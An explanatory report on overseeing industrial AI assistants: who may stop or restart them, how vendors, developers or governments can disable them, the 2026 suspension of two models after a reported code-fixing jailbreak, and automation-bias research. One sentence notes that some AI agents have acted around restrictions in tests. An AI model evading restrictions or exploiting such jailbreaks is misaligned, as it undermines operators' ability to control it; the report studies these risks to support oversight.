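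An engineer who installed the update should not approve its return to service, even if she is honest. She will tend to test for the faults she has already thought of, so she may again miss a fault she missed the first time. She may also be under pressure to show that the project works. The vendor has a similar conflict on a larger scale. As Perez points out, the company that knows most about a model also designs its tests, interprets the results and benefits from keeping it in use.

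She still knows more about the change than anyone else, so she should gather the evidence and explain it to the person who decides. In a small plant there may be nobody else qualified to decide at night. If so, the assistant can stay off until morning, as long as fallback control is adequate.

The evidence should show that the vendor has corrected the fault and that nothing from the faulty version still affects the system. The corrected version should give good advice on the readings from 09:00 to 14:00. Somebody should also confirm that the command queue is clear, that the memory holds no bad notes and that the fallback still works.

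It is harder to decide how long a trial should last. Suppose the faulty version gave bad advice once in every 20 recommendations. If the repair had changed nothing, the chance of 59 good recommendations in a row would be

0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.05

At one recommendation every five minutes, that trial would take about five hours. But consecutive recommendations use almost the same readings, so five hours without a problem would be weaker evidence than the calculation implies. The engineer would learn more from 59 situations recorded on different days.

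The refinery can also return the assistant to service in stages, as Anthropic did with Claude Fable 5 in 2026. The refinery could first limit the assistant to giving advice, then let it write setpoints within narrow limits, and then restore its full range. The AI system in the Darmstadt research factory resumed control automatically, without such stages.

AI rules offer little guidance on reverting an AI system or returning it to service. Perez examined 40 laws, standards and company policies on AI and found binding requirements for stopping a system or service in only seven. None specified who may authorize a return to service or on what evidence. Vietnam's AI law lets the authorities require a reassessment after a serious incident, which could serve as a condition for return, but it does not specify who would then approve the return.

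The survey is probably not exhaustive, and it excludes laws for existing activities that now use AI, such as the process-safety rules a refinery must follow when it restarts a furnace. The start-up check in those rules may not cover an assistant that is returned to service while the furnace is running.

Perez wants every emergency order that stops an AI system to state the conditions for resuming and who may certify that they are met. A refinery could apply the same rule when it shuts down its AI assistant. When the supervisor records that the assistant is out of service, the entry would list the tests the assistant must pass and name the person who will judge the results.

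## When the developer or a government switches the system off

A supervisor can arrange the furnace assistant's return to service if she took it out herself, but not if the vendor, the company that built the model or a government switched it off. Any of them might do so without telling the refinery first, and the plant's staff might be unable to turn the assistant back on.

### How an outsider can disable a system

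The quickest way to switch the assistant off is to block access to a model hosted in the cloud. The refinery's software identifies itself with a digital key at each request, and the assistant stops answering as soon as the cloud service rejects the key. The refinery usually has a contract only with the vendor, and if the model's developer cuts off the vendor, this may surprise both companies.

An assistant running on the plant's own server can still stop working when its licence expires. Some products check the expiry date themselves, while others periodically contact the vendor's licence server. If the assistant renews its licence every 30 days and the vendor closes the licence server the day after a renewal, the assistant will run for another 29 days and then stop, possibly in the middle of the night. A space agency would be unwise to launch a model that has to renew its licence by radio.

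Developers also retire old models to free computers for new ones. In 2025 Anthropic's published policy was to give at least 60 days' notice before retiring a publicly released model. Requests to a retired model fail. Pinning a version protects the refinery from unannounced updates but not from retirement.

Some equipment has its own maintenance modem, through which the manufacturer could send a stop command. Software can also contain a lock that a date, a place or a repair triggers without any command. A contract can let the vendor suspend the service over an unpaid bill or a forbidden use.

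A government can order the vendor to withdraw a system or order the plant to stop using it. Perez proposes emergency authority to order stops at the infrastructure layer as well. An order to a data centre could cut off a hosted assistant even if the vendor and developer refused to cooperate.

| Way of disabling the assistant | Does it stop a system on site with no outside connection? |
|---|---|
| Closing hosted access | No, because the plant runs its own copy |
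| Expiry of a licence | Yes, if the software checks the date or has to renew |
| Retirement of the model | No, but the developer may stop correcting faults |
| Remote command | No, unless the equipment has a modem the plant has overlooked |
| Lock built into the software | Yes |
| End of a contract | Not by itself, but the plant may lose the right to use the software |
| Government order to the vendor | No, though updates may stop |
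| Government order to the plant | Yes, if the plant obeys |

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. They share one underlying model, which is unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Anthropic gave Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, to a small group of organisations to defend against cyberattacks. It released Fable 5 to the public with classifiers, smaller AI systems that block dangerous-looking requests.

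At 5:21 pm Eastern time that Friday, Anthropic received a government directive to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States. The directive covered the company's own foreign employees, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Perez describes the order as an export-control directive from the Commerce Department. He notes that the government has not published it or stated its legal basis, and he cites an Axios report that Anthropic had 90 minutes to take Fable down.

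Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company withdrew both models from everyone because it could not reliably verify nationality in real time. Its other models stayed available. A plant could have switched its assistant to one of those, but it might then have been relying on a model it had never tested.

The government's letter gave no details of its concern. Anthropic understood that somebody had found a jailbreak, a way of getting past the model's safeguards. It considered the jailbreak narrow, consisting mainly of asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. The flaws the model found were minor and already known, and other public models could find them too. Anthropic also thought perfect resistance to jailbreaks was probably impossible, so applying the same standard across the industry would halt new releases. It agreed that a government should be able to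 block unsafe deployments, but said this should happen through "a statutory process that is transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

Researchers at Amazon had reported the jailbreak. In one case Fable had also produced code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic later reported that every model it tested, including a much smaller one of its own, could produce the same demonstration. If so, the suspension did little to limit what attackers could do. But Anthropic ran those tests itself and had a commercial interest in the result, and outsiders cannot weigh them against evidence the government has not published. A government that suspects a serious danger may have good reason to stop a system first and examine the evidence afterwards, but it could still state the conditions for lifting the suspension.

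On 26 June the government approved Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations. It lifted the controls on 30 June, as Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick confirmed (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July, 19 days after the directive. On 30 June, Anthropic could promise customers who used it through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud only that it would restore their access as quickly as possible.

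Those customers got back a slightly different product. Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in over 99 percent of cases but also blocked harmless requests more often during routine coding. When the classifier blocks a request, the software notifies the user and sends the request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. If the refinery's assistant wrote short programs to analyse furnace data, some of them would now come from the older model. The refinery should therefore treat the end of a suspension as a change to the assistant and test the assistant before relying on it again.

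OpenAI faced similar pressure in the same month. It limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to a preview at the government's request. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) quotes OpenAI's objection that such a process should not "become the long-term default". According to Perez, that delay was based on voluntary agreements. A government may therefore be able to keep a model from customers without issuing an order.

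The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, advises developers and their customers to consider whether they need controls based on users' nationality. Such controls would let most customers keep access under a similar order, but an assistant in a control room might work for the evening operator and stop when a colleague with a foreign passport took over. On the International Space Station, an American astronaut might keep access while her Japanese crewmate lost it.

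### Anthropic and the Department of Defense

The June directive worked because Anthropic hosted the models or supplied them through other companies' clouds. A dispute with the US Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, raised the question of what a developer can do to a model running on a customer's own secure networks.

*Anthropic vs DoW preliminary injunction ruling*, an order that Judge Rita Lin of the federal court in San Francisco issued in March 2026, gives the background. Defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in November 2024 through the software company Palantir. From March 2025 the Department of War (DoW) used a version built for national security, under a usage policy that ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. That autumn the department asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses", and Anthropic agreed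 to all except those two.

Anthropic argued that Claude was not reliable enough for either. In a surveillance task, for example, it might retrieve far more information than anyone intended. The department held that no company should dictate its operational decisions. On 24 February 2026, according to evidence the government did not rebut, Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to drop the restrictions, or he would designate the company a supply-chain risk. He also said he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without them. According to ASIS International's *Anthropic Refusal*, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied that the threats contradicted each other, since one treated the company as a danger to national security and the other treated Claude as essential to it.

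On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave departments such as Defense six months to phase it out. Hegseth announced the designation the same day and said Anthropic would keep serving the Defense Department for up to six months. According to the company, Amodei had already offered to help with an orderly handover.

The president's order appears to have covered NASA as well, but Perseverance's team could have gone back to planning the rover's routes without Claude.

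The administration also alleged that Anthropic could tamper with Claude in wartime. Thiyagu Ramasamy, the company's head of public sector, denied this in a March court filing, writing that Anthropic "does not have the access required to disable the technology", as quoted in AI News' *Anthropic Denies It Could Sabotage AI Tools During War* (2026). In April the company told an appeals court that once the Pentagon had deployed Claude, Anthropic could not see it or technically control it and had no "kill switch", according to Axios' *Anthropic* (2026). The company added that the Pentagon could test models before deployment.

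According to Newsday, that claim applies to classified military networks. It did not apply to Anthropic's hosted service, because the company withdrew Fable from all its customers less than two months later. A refinery that asks its vendor about a kill switch should therefore ask about its own installation, since the answer may differ for another customer using the same model.

Anthropic brought two lawsuits because the department had relied on two laws, and the courts have disagreed. Judge Lin blocked the government's measures in March. On 27 August she ruled for Anthropic on four of five claims and found that the designation was retaliation for the company's public criticism. Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government’s Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation* reports that she found the department's risk assessment rested on a "core misunderstanding" of how the technology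 works. She did not require the department to keep Claude, and a government lawyer said the department would finish removing Anthropic's products by 30 September, according to Outlook Business' *Anthropic Wins Court Fight Against Pentagon Blacklisting Over AI Safety*.

The federal appeals court in Washington, which considered the other law, refused in April to suspend the designation while it heard the case. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* explains that the judges gave more weight to the military's choice of AI suppliers during an active conflict than to one company's financial loss. On 25 September they upheld the designation by two votes to one.

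Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to prevent work the department considered authorized. The majority noted that Anthropic admits to encoding restrictions into Claude, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). It did not doubt the company's good intentions, but held that the law depends on what a company does, not why. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", as Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* reports.

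Anthropic asked for a rehearing on 13 October, including by the full court. The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* summarizes Anthropic's argument that the majority had turned a law aimed at hostile foreign actors into one that could reach any government contractor. Foretek (2026) reports in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* that the government opposed the request on 18 November. Two days later, the court had not decided whether to rehear the case, but Morse (2026) thought it probably would, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* The designation under that law stands for now.

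Anthropic's denial and the majority's fear can both be well founded, because a developer with no access to a running model may still have trained it to decline certain tasks before delivery, and can add restrictions to the next version. The customer can test each version first, but will find only the restrictions that someone thinks to test for. Running the assistant on site at the refinery therefore prevents the developer from changing it overnight, but does not remove anything already built into it.

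### The lock in the Polish trains

A dispute over passenger trains in Poland involved a built-in lock of this kind. In 2022 several Impuls trains run by the regional railway of Lower Silesia would not start after SPS, an independent workshop, had serviced them. Their manufacturer, Newag, had competed for the same maintenance work and lost. The trains' computers showed no fault to explain this, so SPS hired three security researchers from the group Dragon Sector to examine the control software.

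The researchers said they found code that immobilized a train under certain conditions. One version did so after the train had stood for about ten days at the coordinates of particular workshops, including those of Newag's competitors. Another did so when it detected a replacement part with a different serial number. On some trains, pressing an undocumented sequence of buttons in the cab released the lock. The researchers presented these findings at a hackers' conference in Hamburg in December 2023.

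Newag denied building in any deliberate fault. It suggested that someone else had tampered with the software, called the accusations a smear by competitors and warned that altered trains could be unsafe. The researchers replied that they had not altered the software and that the trains still ran Newag's original version. Newag sued SPS and the researchers for copyright infringement and unfair competition. Polish prosecutors also investigated the locks. At the end of 2024, no court had decided the civil claims or established who had written the code.

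If the researchers are right, the railway owned its trains but could not choose who repaired them. Cutting the trains' radio links would not have helped, because the lock used only the time and the train's position. A furnace assistant could contain a similar condition, such as stopping when another company replaces a thermometer. The refinery can ask the vendor for a written list of everything that makes the product stop. It can also run a test copy with the clock set a year ahead, which would expose a lock based on a date but probably not one based on a serial number.

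### Should the developer keep an off switch?

The best reason for a developer to have an off switch is that it can learn of a fault before any single customer does. If a fault appears at a plant once in 4,000 days of operation, one refinery would see it about every 11 years, while a developer serving 40 refineries would hear of a case about every 100 days. By the second case, the developer may know that the assistant is dangerous at all 40 sites, even though 38 have had no trouble. Carmakers recall vehicles for the same reason, and European law can require an AI provider to withdraw or recall a dangerous system.

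Misuse is another reason for the developer to be able to cut off access. Somebody who steals the refinery's key can use the assistant until the vendor closes the account, and the refinery may be the last to notice. Anthropic keeps customers' Fable data for 30 days to investigate jailbreaks, but it could do little about the misuse it discovered if it couldn't cut off the users responsible.

One argument for leaving control with the operating organisation is that the vendor cannot see conditions at the site. A switch-off that is sensible at most refineries may be dangerous at one where a furnace is halfway through start-up or the only operator who can run it by hand is off sick. Another is that a vendor might use the switch to win a dispute over money or repairs.

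The Pentagon's supporters base their argument on accountability. In a post that MeriTalk quotes, acting Attorney General Todd Blanche wrote that operational control belongs to the president and the department, "not a tech company". In a statement published by the America First Policy Institute, the institute's Joel Thayer objects to a company becoming embedded in military systems "while reserving a private veto over lawful operations". Their complaint is mainly about restrictions on use. Anthropic had disclosed those restrictions, and Judge Lin noted that everyone agreed the department was free to choose another vendor. That freedom is less useful to a customer that learns of a restriction only after it has come to depend on the product.

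A refinery must already be able to run without its assistant at any moment, because a network cable can fail. If its fallback control works, a sudden switch-off by the vendor should be inconvenient but not dangerous. An unannounced change to the assistant is worse, because the controller can switch to fallback control when setpoints stop arriving, but nothing triggers that switch if they keep arriving three degrees too high.

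It would therefore be reasonable to let the vendor stop an advisory assistant immediately. For an assistant that writes setpoints, the vendor could issue a notice requiring the refinery to stop it within, say, two hours. The operator would put the furnace on fallback control and then choose when to stop the assistant within that time. The vendor could cut the connection immediately if it had evidence that an intruder was controlling the assistant.

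CISA advises plants to have vendors specify when AI features can be enabled or disabled, "with control given to the operator". The contract should also name the role in the plant that holds this control. A vendor that enables a new feature on its own initiative may change the assistant as much as one that disables a feature.

No contract can stop a government from giving the vendor an order. The agencies warn that businesses based abroad are subject to their own governments' laws and may have to follow orders that go against a customer's interests. A European refinery using Fable in June would have been in that position.

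### Preparing for the loss

A notice period is useful only if it is longer than the time needed to replace the model. The refinery might need two weeks to try a new model on recorded furnace situations, four weeks to run it in shadow mode and two weeks for approval and training, a total of 56 days. If the developer gave 60 days' notice before retiring the old model, the refinery would have four days to spare. If the vendor took ten days to pass on that notice, the refinery would be six days short. Its contract should therefore require the vendor to forward such notices the same day.

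Anthropic says it would begin deploying countermeasures against the most severe jailbreaks, such as one that attackers are using to devastate a power grid, as soon as it had confirmed their severity. These countermeasures might change a hosted model's answers without notice while the refinery was using it. The contract can still require the vendor to report the change within an hour, so the supervisor can decide whether to leave the assistant on.

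A local copy protects the refinery if the developer closes its account or retires the model, but many developers do not let customers hold copies of their best models. The refinery could use an open-weight model, whose developer publishes the file for anyone to download. It could also pay for an escrow agreement, under which a third party keeps a copy and releases it if the vendor closes down. The refinery needs the right to keep using its copy, and the copy must not depend on a licence server. Nobody outside can recall the copy, so if the developer announces a dangerous fault, someone at the refinery has to read the announcement and switch the copy off.

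A second model can shorten the interruption. During the June suspension, customers could switch to Anthropic's other models, but a measure against the whole company, like the president's February order, would have cut those off too. A backup from a different developer is safer in this respect, provided the refinery tests it whenever it tests the main model.

Fallback control needs a longer test than most plants would think of giving it. At Yokkaichi, going back to manual adjustments every 15 minutes for the 19 days that Fable was unavailable would take

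4 × 24 × 19 = 1,824 adjustments

An hour's drill can test whether the mode switch works and somebody remembers what to do, but not whether the plant has enough people to keep running for nearly three weeks. Rosenbacke and colleagues write that a stop authority nobody has used or tested is "a claim, not a fact", and the same is true of a fallback. The refinery could disconnect the assistant for a full week each year, on a date the operators do not choose, and count the missed adjustments and the overtime.

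## Whether people with the authority to intervene do so, and do so correctly

Even if a refinery practises running without its assistant, an operator still has to decide when the assistant is wrong. Intervention can fail in three ways. The operator may do nothing while the furnace overheats. She may intervene and make things worse, for example by rejecting a correct warning. Or she may take the right action, but the equipment cancels it. A louder alarm might help if she has missed the danger, but not if she has misunderstood it or the equipment cancels her action.

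### Three accidents

In 2014, staff at DuPont's La Porte plant blamed high pressure in the vent pipes on condensate, when the cause was liquid methyl mercaptan. The US Chemical Safety Board traced the liquid to work on a blocked feed line. Workers had warmed the line and opened valves that connected it to the vents, and when the blockage cleared, methyl mercaptan flowed into them. Staff regularly drained condensate from the vent pipes, so they went to drain them again, inside an enclosed building. Three operators and their shift supervisor died.

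They needed to stop the flow and leave the building, and everyone there had the authority to order it. But the supervisor and the operators blamed condensate, which had been the cause many times before. An AI assistant trained on the plant's records might well have suggested condensate for the same reason. To find the real cause, somebody had to connect the pressure with the work on the blocked line.

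At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, operators intervened and made the accident much worse. Early on 28 March 1979, the pumps supplying water to the steam generators stopped. The reactor shut down automatically and a relief valve opened to lower the pressure, but stuck open. The valve's light in the control room showed the electrical command sent to the valve, not its actual position, so the operators believed the valve had closed. Cooling water escaped through it for more than two hours.

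Emergency pumps started automatically about two minutes into the Three Mile Island accident. Within a few minutes the operators cut them back, because the system appeared too full on one gauge and their training had stressed the danger of overfilling it. About half the core melted. A presidential commission concluded that the accident would have been relatively insignificant if the operators had left the emergency cooling on.

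The operators had licences and full authority over the pumps, but lacked the information they needed to use that authority well. Operators at a similar reactor had cut back the same kind of pumps in 1977. An engineer at the manufacturer had recommended clearer instructions, which never reached Three Mile Island.

The pilots of two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft knew they had to raise the nose, but the aircraft kept lowering it. A function called MCAS moved part of the tail to push the nose down when a single sensor indicated that the nose was too high, and on both flights that sensor was giving false readings. During the Lion Air flight of October 2018, the captain used the switches on his control wheel to raise the nose more than 20 times, and each time MCAS soon pushed it down again. Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manual.

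The crew could have disabled MCAS with two cutout switches, as another crew had done on the same aircraft the day before. Boeing had assumed that pilots would recognize the fault and respond within seconds, despite the other warnings it set off. The Ethiopian Airlines crew in March 2019 did use the switches, but then had to move the tail surface with a hand wheel that was too hard to turn at that speed. They apparently restored the electric power, and MCAS pushed the nose down again. The two crashes killed 346 people.

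A captain has final legal authority over the aircraft, but that authority helped either crew very little, because using it required understanding a function they had not been told enough about and turning a wheel they could not move.

At Three Mile Island, the operators were wrong to override the automatic emergency pumps, but on the 737 MAX the pilots were right to resist MCAS, an automatic flight control function. Always letting the automation prevail would have kept cooling water in the reactor but would not have prevented the crashes, and always giving people the last word would have done the reverse. The pumps were responding to a real loss of pressure measured by several instruments, whereas MCAS relied on a single sensor. An engineer deciding whether an operator may overrule an automatic function should therefore look first at the evidence that triggers it.

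### How often people follow wrong advice

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on automated output instead of checking for oneself. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, an article about hiring software, quotes a definition by Mosier and colleagues that distinguishes two errors. A person makes a commission error by following bad advice, as the furnace operator would if she entered a recommended setpoint that was too high. A person makes an omission error by missing a problem because the automation has not reported it, as the operator would if she overlooked a hot tube because the assistant had given no warning.

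People can also trust automation too little. Parasuraman and Riley's 1997 analysis, summarized in *AI-induced deskilling in orthopedic surgery*, distinguishes misuse (relying on automation too much) from disuse (neglecting automation that would help). Operators who learn only to distrust the assistant may start ignoring its correct warnings.

The medical review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues measured commission errors among 27 radiologists. Each radiologist rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated 79.7 percent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8 percent when it was wrong. The most experienced did better, but their accuracy still fell from 82.3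 to 45.5 percent when the suggestion was wrong.

*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) reports a much lower automation-bias rate, about 7 percent, among medical experts estimating the share of tumour cells in tissue samples. In 560 assessments with AI support, the experts changed their minds about whether the share exceeded 25 percent only 67 times. Good advice corrected a mistake in 29 of these cases, and bad advice replaced a correct judgement in the other 38. Time pressure did not make such errors more frequent but seemed to make them larger.

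These results differ less than they seem to, because the 7 percent is a share of all assessments, including those with good advice, whereas the radiologists' accuracy fell on the cases where the advice was wrong. Accuracy when the advice is wrong is the more useful measure for the refinery, because an assistant that is nearly always right will produce few errors overall, even if the operator accepts every one of its mistakes.

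Seeing contrary evidence does not always protect people from an AI's errors. Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* describes an experiment in which 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses judged which patients would soon need urgent care. Accurate AI predictions improved their performance by 50 to 60 percent. The most inaccurate predictions worsened it by more than 100 percent on the researchers' measure, even when participants could see patient data that contradicted the prediction.

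The effect may be weaker among people doing their own jobs. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Those four all tested experts on realistic tasks, while many of the nine used online workers with little reason to check the answers. Another review, *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), found that 20 of 22 studies of reliance on AI used lay people or online workers. A night operator with years of experience has more knowledge and more at stake than those participants, but so did the radiologists.

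Most of this evidence also concerns commission errors. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared West Point cadets with the general public and found automation bias in 3.9 to 9.0 percent of cases, depending on the group. It tested only whether people switched to a wrong answer, so it would not have detected someone who did nothing because the AI system gave no warning. In *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) use the term "passive loss of control" for the point at which people stop meaningfully overseeing an AI system. An operator could reach that point without accepting any bad recommendations.

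### Tests in simulated control rooms

*Managing the unexpected* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment on a simulated formaldehyde plant, a setting closer to the refinery. The experiment included 92 people, mainly chemical engineering students, and the analysis covered 87 of them. The first group had an ordinary alarm system. The second had alarms ranked by importance, the third also had on-screen procedures, and the fourth had all this plus an AI system that detected faults early, explained their possible consequences and listed the steps to recover.

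Each participant dealt with three faults. In the first two, the pressure in a methanol tank fell and the participant had to adjust the nitrogen supply or switch to a backup. In the third, a reactor was at risk of overheating amid a flood of alarms, and the participant had to keep it running safely for 18 minutes while a colleague in the field repaired the cooling.

With AI advice, people reacted faster in the tank faults and restored the pressure sooner than with on-screen procedures alone. In the alarm flood, the only significant difference was that they acknowledged more alarms, which is no benefit in itself. The advice did not significantly reduce the error rate in any of the three faults. Ranking the alarms did reduce it during the flood, but participants with ranked alarms were also slower to respond and set the cooling less accurately.

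The result for alarm ranking is uncertain. The researchers made 96 statistical comparisons, and if nothing had any effect, about

96 × 0.05 ≈ 5

of them would still appear significant at the usual threshold. Ranking the alarms passed that threshold only narrowly, so it could be one of the five. The gains in speed from AI advice were much clearer. The experiment did not report what happened when the advice was wrong, however, and that is when the operator would most need to intervene.

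*Real-Time Fatigue Monitoring Using sEMG and HRV Sensors for Industrial Operators* explains that licensed nuclear operators are hard to recruit for experiments because of their shifts and training, so it used 23 college students, who may behave differently from experienced staff. Nuclear researchers have nevertheless tested computer advice on professionals for decades. In a 1991 experiment at the Halden reactor project in Norway, described in *Effects of Using a Diagnostic Rule-Based Expert System*, a program built from written rules improved operators' diagnoses in a full reactor simulator.

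Newer systems can diagnose more faults, but *Cognitive-Based State Diagnosis Module for Operator Decision Support in Nuclear Power Plants* (Cho and Lee, 2026) notes that researchers have paid little attention to how operators should receive the results. Operators also have little experience with AI advice in real control rooms. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (2025) calls its use in electricity-grid control rooms "still in its infancy". GridOptions, one of the first tools there, offers operators several plans for relieving an overloaded line and leaves the choice to them.

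### Losing track and losing skill

An operator who has spent six hours watching a furnace without controlling it may need time to understand what is happening before she can act. Researchers call this the out-of-the-loop problem. In 1995 Endsley and Kiris gave people a navigation task with help from an expert system, which then failed. People who had been less aware of the situation took longer to decide what to do, and people were less aware when the system had done more of the work. This delay leaves even a skilled operator less time to override the system.

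Skills can also fade, some faster than others. Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator in 2014. Their ability to read the instruments and steer by hand was mostly intact, even when they rarely practised. They had more trouble recognizing failed instruments and keeping track of their position without the map display. By analogy, the furnace operator may still be able to work the fuel valve but struggle to predict the temperature 20 minutes ahead.

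Doctors may lose skill within months of starting to use AI. In 2025 Budzyń and colleagues compared 1,443 colonoscopies that doctors at four Polish centres performed without AI, before and after the centres introduced an AI aid. The doctors found precancerous growths in 28.4 percent of patients before and 22.4 percent after. The study was not randomised, so other changes at the centres could explain part of the drop. But the result is worrying for Yokkaichi, where the AI system has been moving the valves for more than four years.

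### Why pilots continue a bad approach

People may fail to intervene even when they understand the situation and have the skill, the authority and a clear rule. Airlines generally require pilots to break off a landing and climb away (a go-around) if the aircraft is too fast, too high or otherwise unstable close to the ground. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, crews go around in only about 3 percent of unstable approaches.

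The other 97 percent nearly always end in a safe landing, so pilots learn that continuing works. A go-around also uses fuel and time and has its own risks. The furnace operator could learn the same lesson. If she has let the assistant run slightly outside its limits on 30 nights without incident, she will probably do so again on the thirty-first, when the tubes may have less margin left.

### What stopped AI systems in recorded incidents

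About 80 percent of the 1,213 AI incidents that Perez analysed involved no stop while the harm was under way. He took the incidents from a public database and left out those in which AI was incidental to the harm. In 340 of the 972 incidents without a stop, one was available but nobody used it, as with the Davis station escalator. In the other 632, a stop would have been possible, but the technology or the legal or institutional authority for it was missing.

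| Type of harm | Authority missing | Technology missing | Share with technology missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economic | 128 | 11 | 8% |
| Societal | 129 | 14 | 10% |
| Informational | 236 | 50 | 17% |
| Physical | 13 | 51 | 80% |

The bottom row, which would include incidents involving furnaces and rovers, contains only 64 incidents. Of the 51 where technology was missing, 18 involved chatbots, mostly in cases of self-harm or bad medical advice, and 15 involved vehicles. The row therefore provides little evidence about an AI system controlling a furnace.

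Two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, separately coded the incidents in the first round. They agreed in about 80 percent of incidents on what, if anything, had stopped the system, but in only about 60 percent on whether a stop had been feasible. After correction for chance, their agreement was 0.46 and 0.32 respectively, on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

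Perez settled disagreements between the models by rules he had fixed in advance and decided the cases involving physical harm or autonomous systems himself. He also checked 24 difficult cases on which the models had agreed and changed the answer in 5. The models relied on reports that sometimes left out important details. For example, a journalist might not know whether an operator had a stop button.

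The finding that most harmful systems kept running is more reliable than the division between cases where an available stop went unused and cases where no stop existed. Nobody measured how well the models agreed on whether authority or technology was missing. The figures for missing authority also depend on a rule that counted fake images and similar content as a legal gap. Someone who considers such content technically hard to block could count many of those cases as missing technology instead.

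### Training and drills

Operators should know how often the assistant is wrong and under what conditions. In a mine-detection experiment, *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias* found that people who knew an automated aid's false-alarm rate were less swayed by its tendency to report mines. The refinery could tell its operators, for example, that the assistant is usually reliable but has recommended too much heat in one out of ten start-ups. However, training is limited by what the trainers know. The operators at Three Mile Island followed their training, and Boeing had not told pilots about a function, so it could not have trained them to handle it.

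Drills matter more as the assistant improves. Suppose it gives 12 recommendations a shift and one in 1,000 is dangerous. An operator would meet a dangerous one about every

1,000 ÷ 12 ≈ 83 shifts

or roughly every five or six months if she works 15 shifts a month. That is too seldom to stay in practice. A simulator could give her a wrong recommendation every month, along with several correct ones that look odd, so that she does not learn to reject everything unusual. The drill should also begin after a long quiet spell, since an operator who has just sat down expecting a fault is already alert.

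Another option is to require her to choose a setpoint before she sees the assistant's. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) supports this idea but also suggests a drawback. People who saw the AI system's two leading answers did much better when it was right, but adopted its wrong answers more often than not. People who answered parts of the question without seeing its answers avoided that problem but gained little when it was right. The refinery could therefore reserve this method for large or unusual changes, where an independent check is worth the delay.

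Rejecting advice should also take no more work than accepting it. In an experiment with 2,784 people, reported in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), participants were less likely to correct a wrong AI suggestion when correcting it took extra effort. If a refinery operator can accept a setpoint with one click but has to write a paragraph to refuse it, the interface encourages her to accept. It could instead let her refuse with one click and explain later.

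### Alarms and automatic stops

Adding alarms can make matters worse where operators already get too many, as at Petromidia. According to *Identifying NPP operator stressors using grounded theory*, a study of nuclear control rooms, false alarms are a particular problem because operators must put effort into checking whether each signal is real. The refinery should rank its existing alarms before adding any for the assistant. It should also check that each indicator measures what operators think it measures. Operators at Three Mile Island would have learned more from a light connected to the valve itself than from another alarm.

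Amazu and colleagues suggest that control-room software could use records such as response times and acknowledged alarms to predict when an operator is about to fail, and offer help. This might detect an operator who is overwhelmed but miss one who sits quietly because she trusts the assistant, since her records could look much like those of an operator with nothing to do. Operators may also resent the software if managers use the records to judge them.

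Operators can get bored or assume that an alarm has its usual cause. An automatic stop avoids both problems, and it is the best remedy for dangers that develop too fast for a person to handle. It can still act on a false reading, so designers have to limit what it may do. Boeing's corrected MCAS compares two sensors, responds only once to each event it detects, and cannot push the nose down harder than the pilots can pull it up. Operators can also make the opposite mistake and shut down a safety system that is needed, so reactor procedures now set conditions that must be met before they cut back emergency cooling.

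Some AI agents have acted around restrictions in tests, so a stop should not depend on the system's cooperation.

### Freedom from blame for a false stop

An operator who fears punishment for an unnecessary shutdown may wait until she is certain, by which time it may be too late. Suppose a shutdown costs $200,000, including the risk of the shutdown itself, and a burst tube would cost $50 million. Stopping the furnace is worthwhile whenever the chance of a burst is greater than

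200,000 ÷ 50,000,000 = 0.004

or 1 in 250. If she stopped it every time the chance was just above that level, about 249 of every 250 stops would turn out to have been unnecessary, and all of them would have been right. A manager who judges her by the result would call nearly all of them mistakes.

The refinery should therefore judge a stop by what the operator knew at the time, and its written procedures should protect anyone who stops the furnace or the assistant in good faith. They need not cover someone who presses the button to get a longer break. If false stops are frequent, engineers should look for a bad sensor or a poorly chosen limit.

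Protection from blame is probably not enough to get people to intervene. Many airlines promise not to punish pilots for a go-around, yet most crews still continue unstable approaches. Airlines know this because flight recorders also capture the approaches that crews continued. A refinery usually investigates shutdowns but not the nights when somebody should have ordered one. It could search its records each month for times when the readings met the written conditions for stopping the assistant, and ask the operators on those shifts why they left it on.

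## How accountability is divided between developer, operating organisation and supervisor

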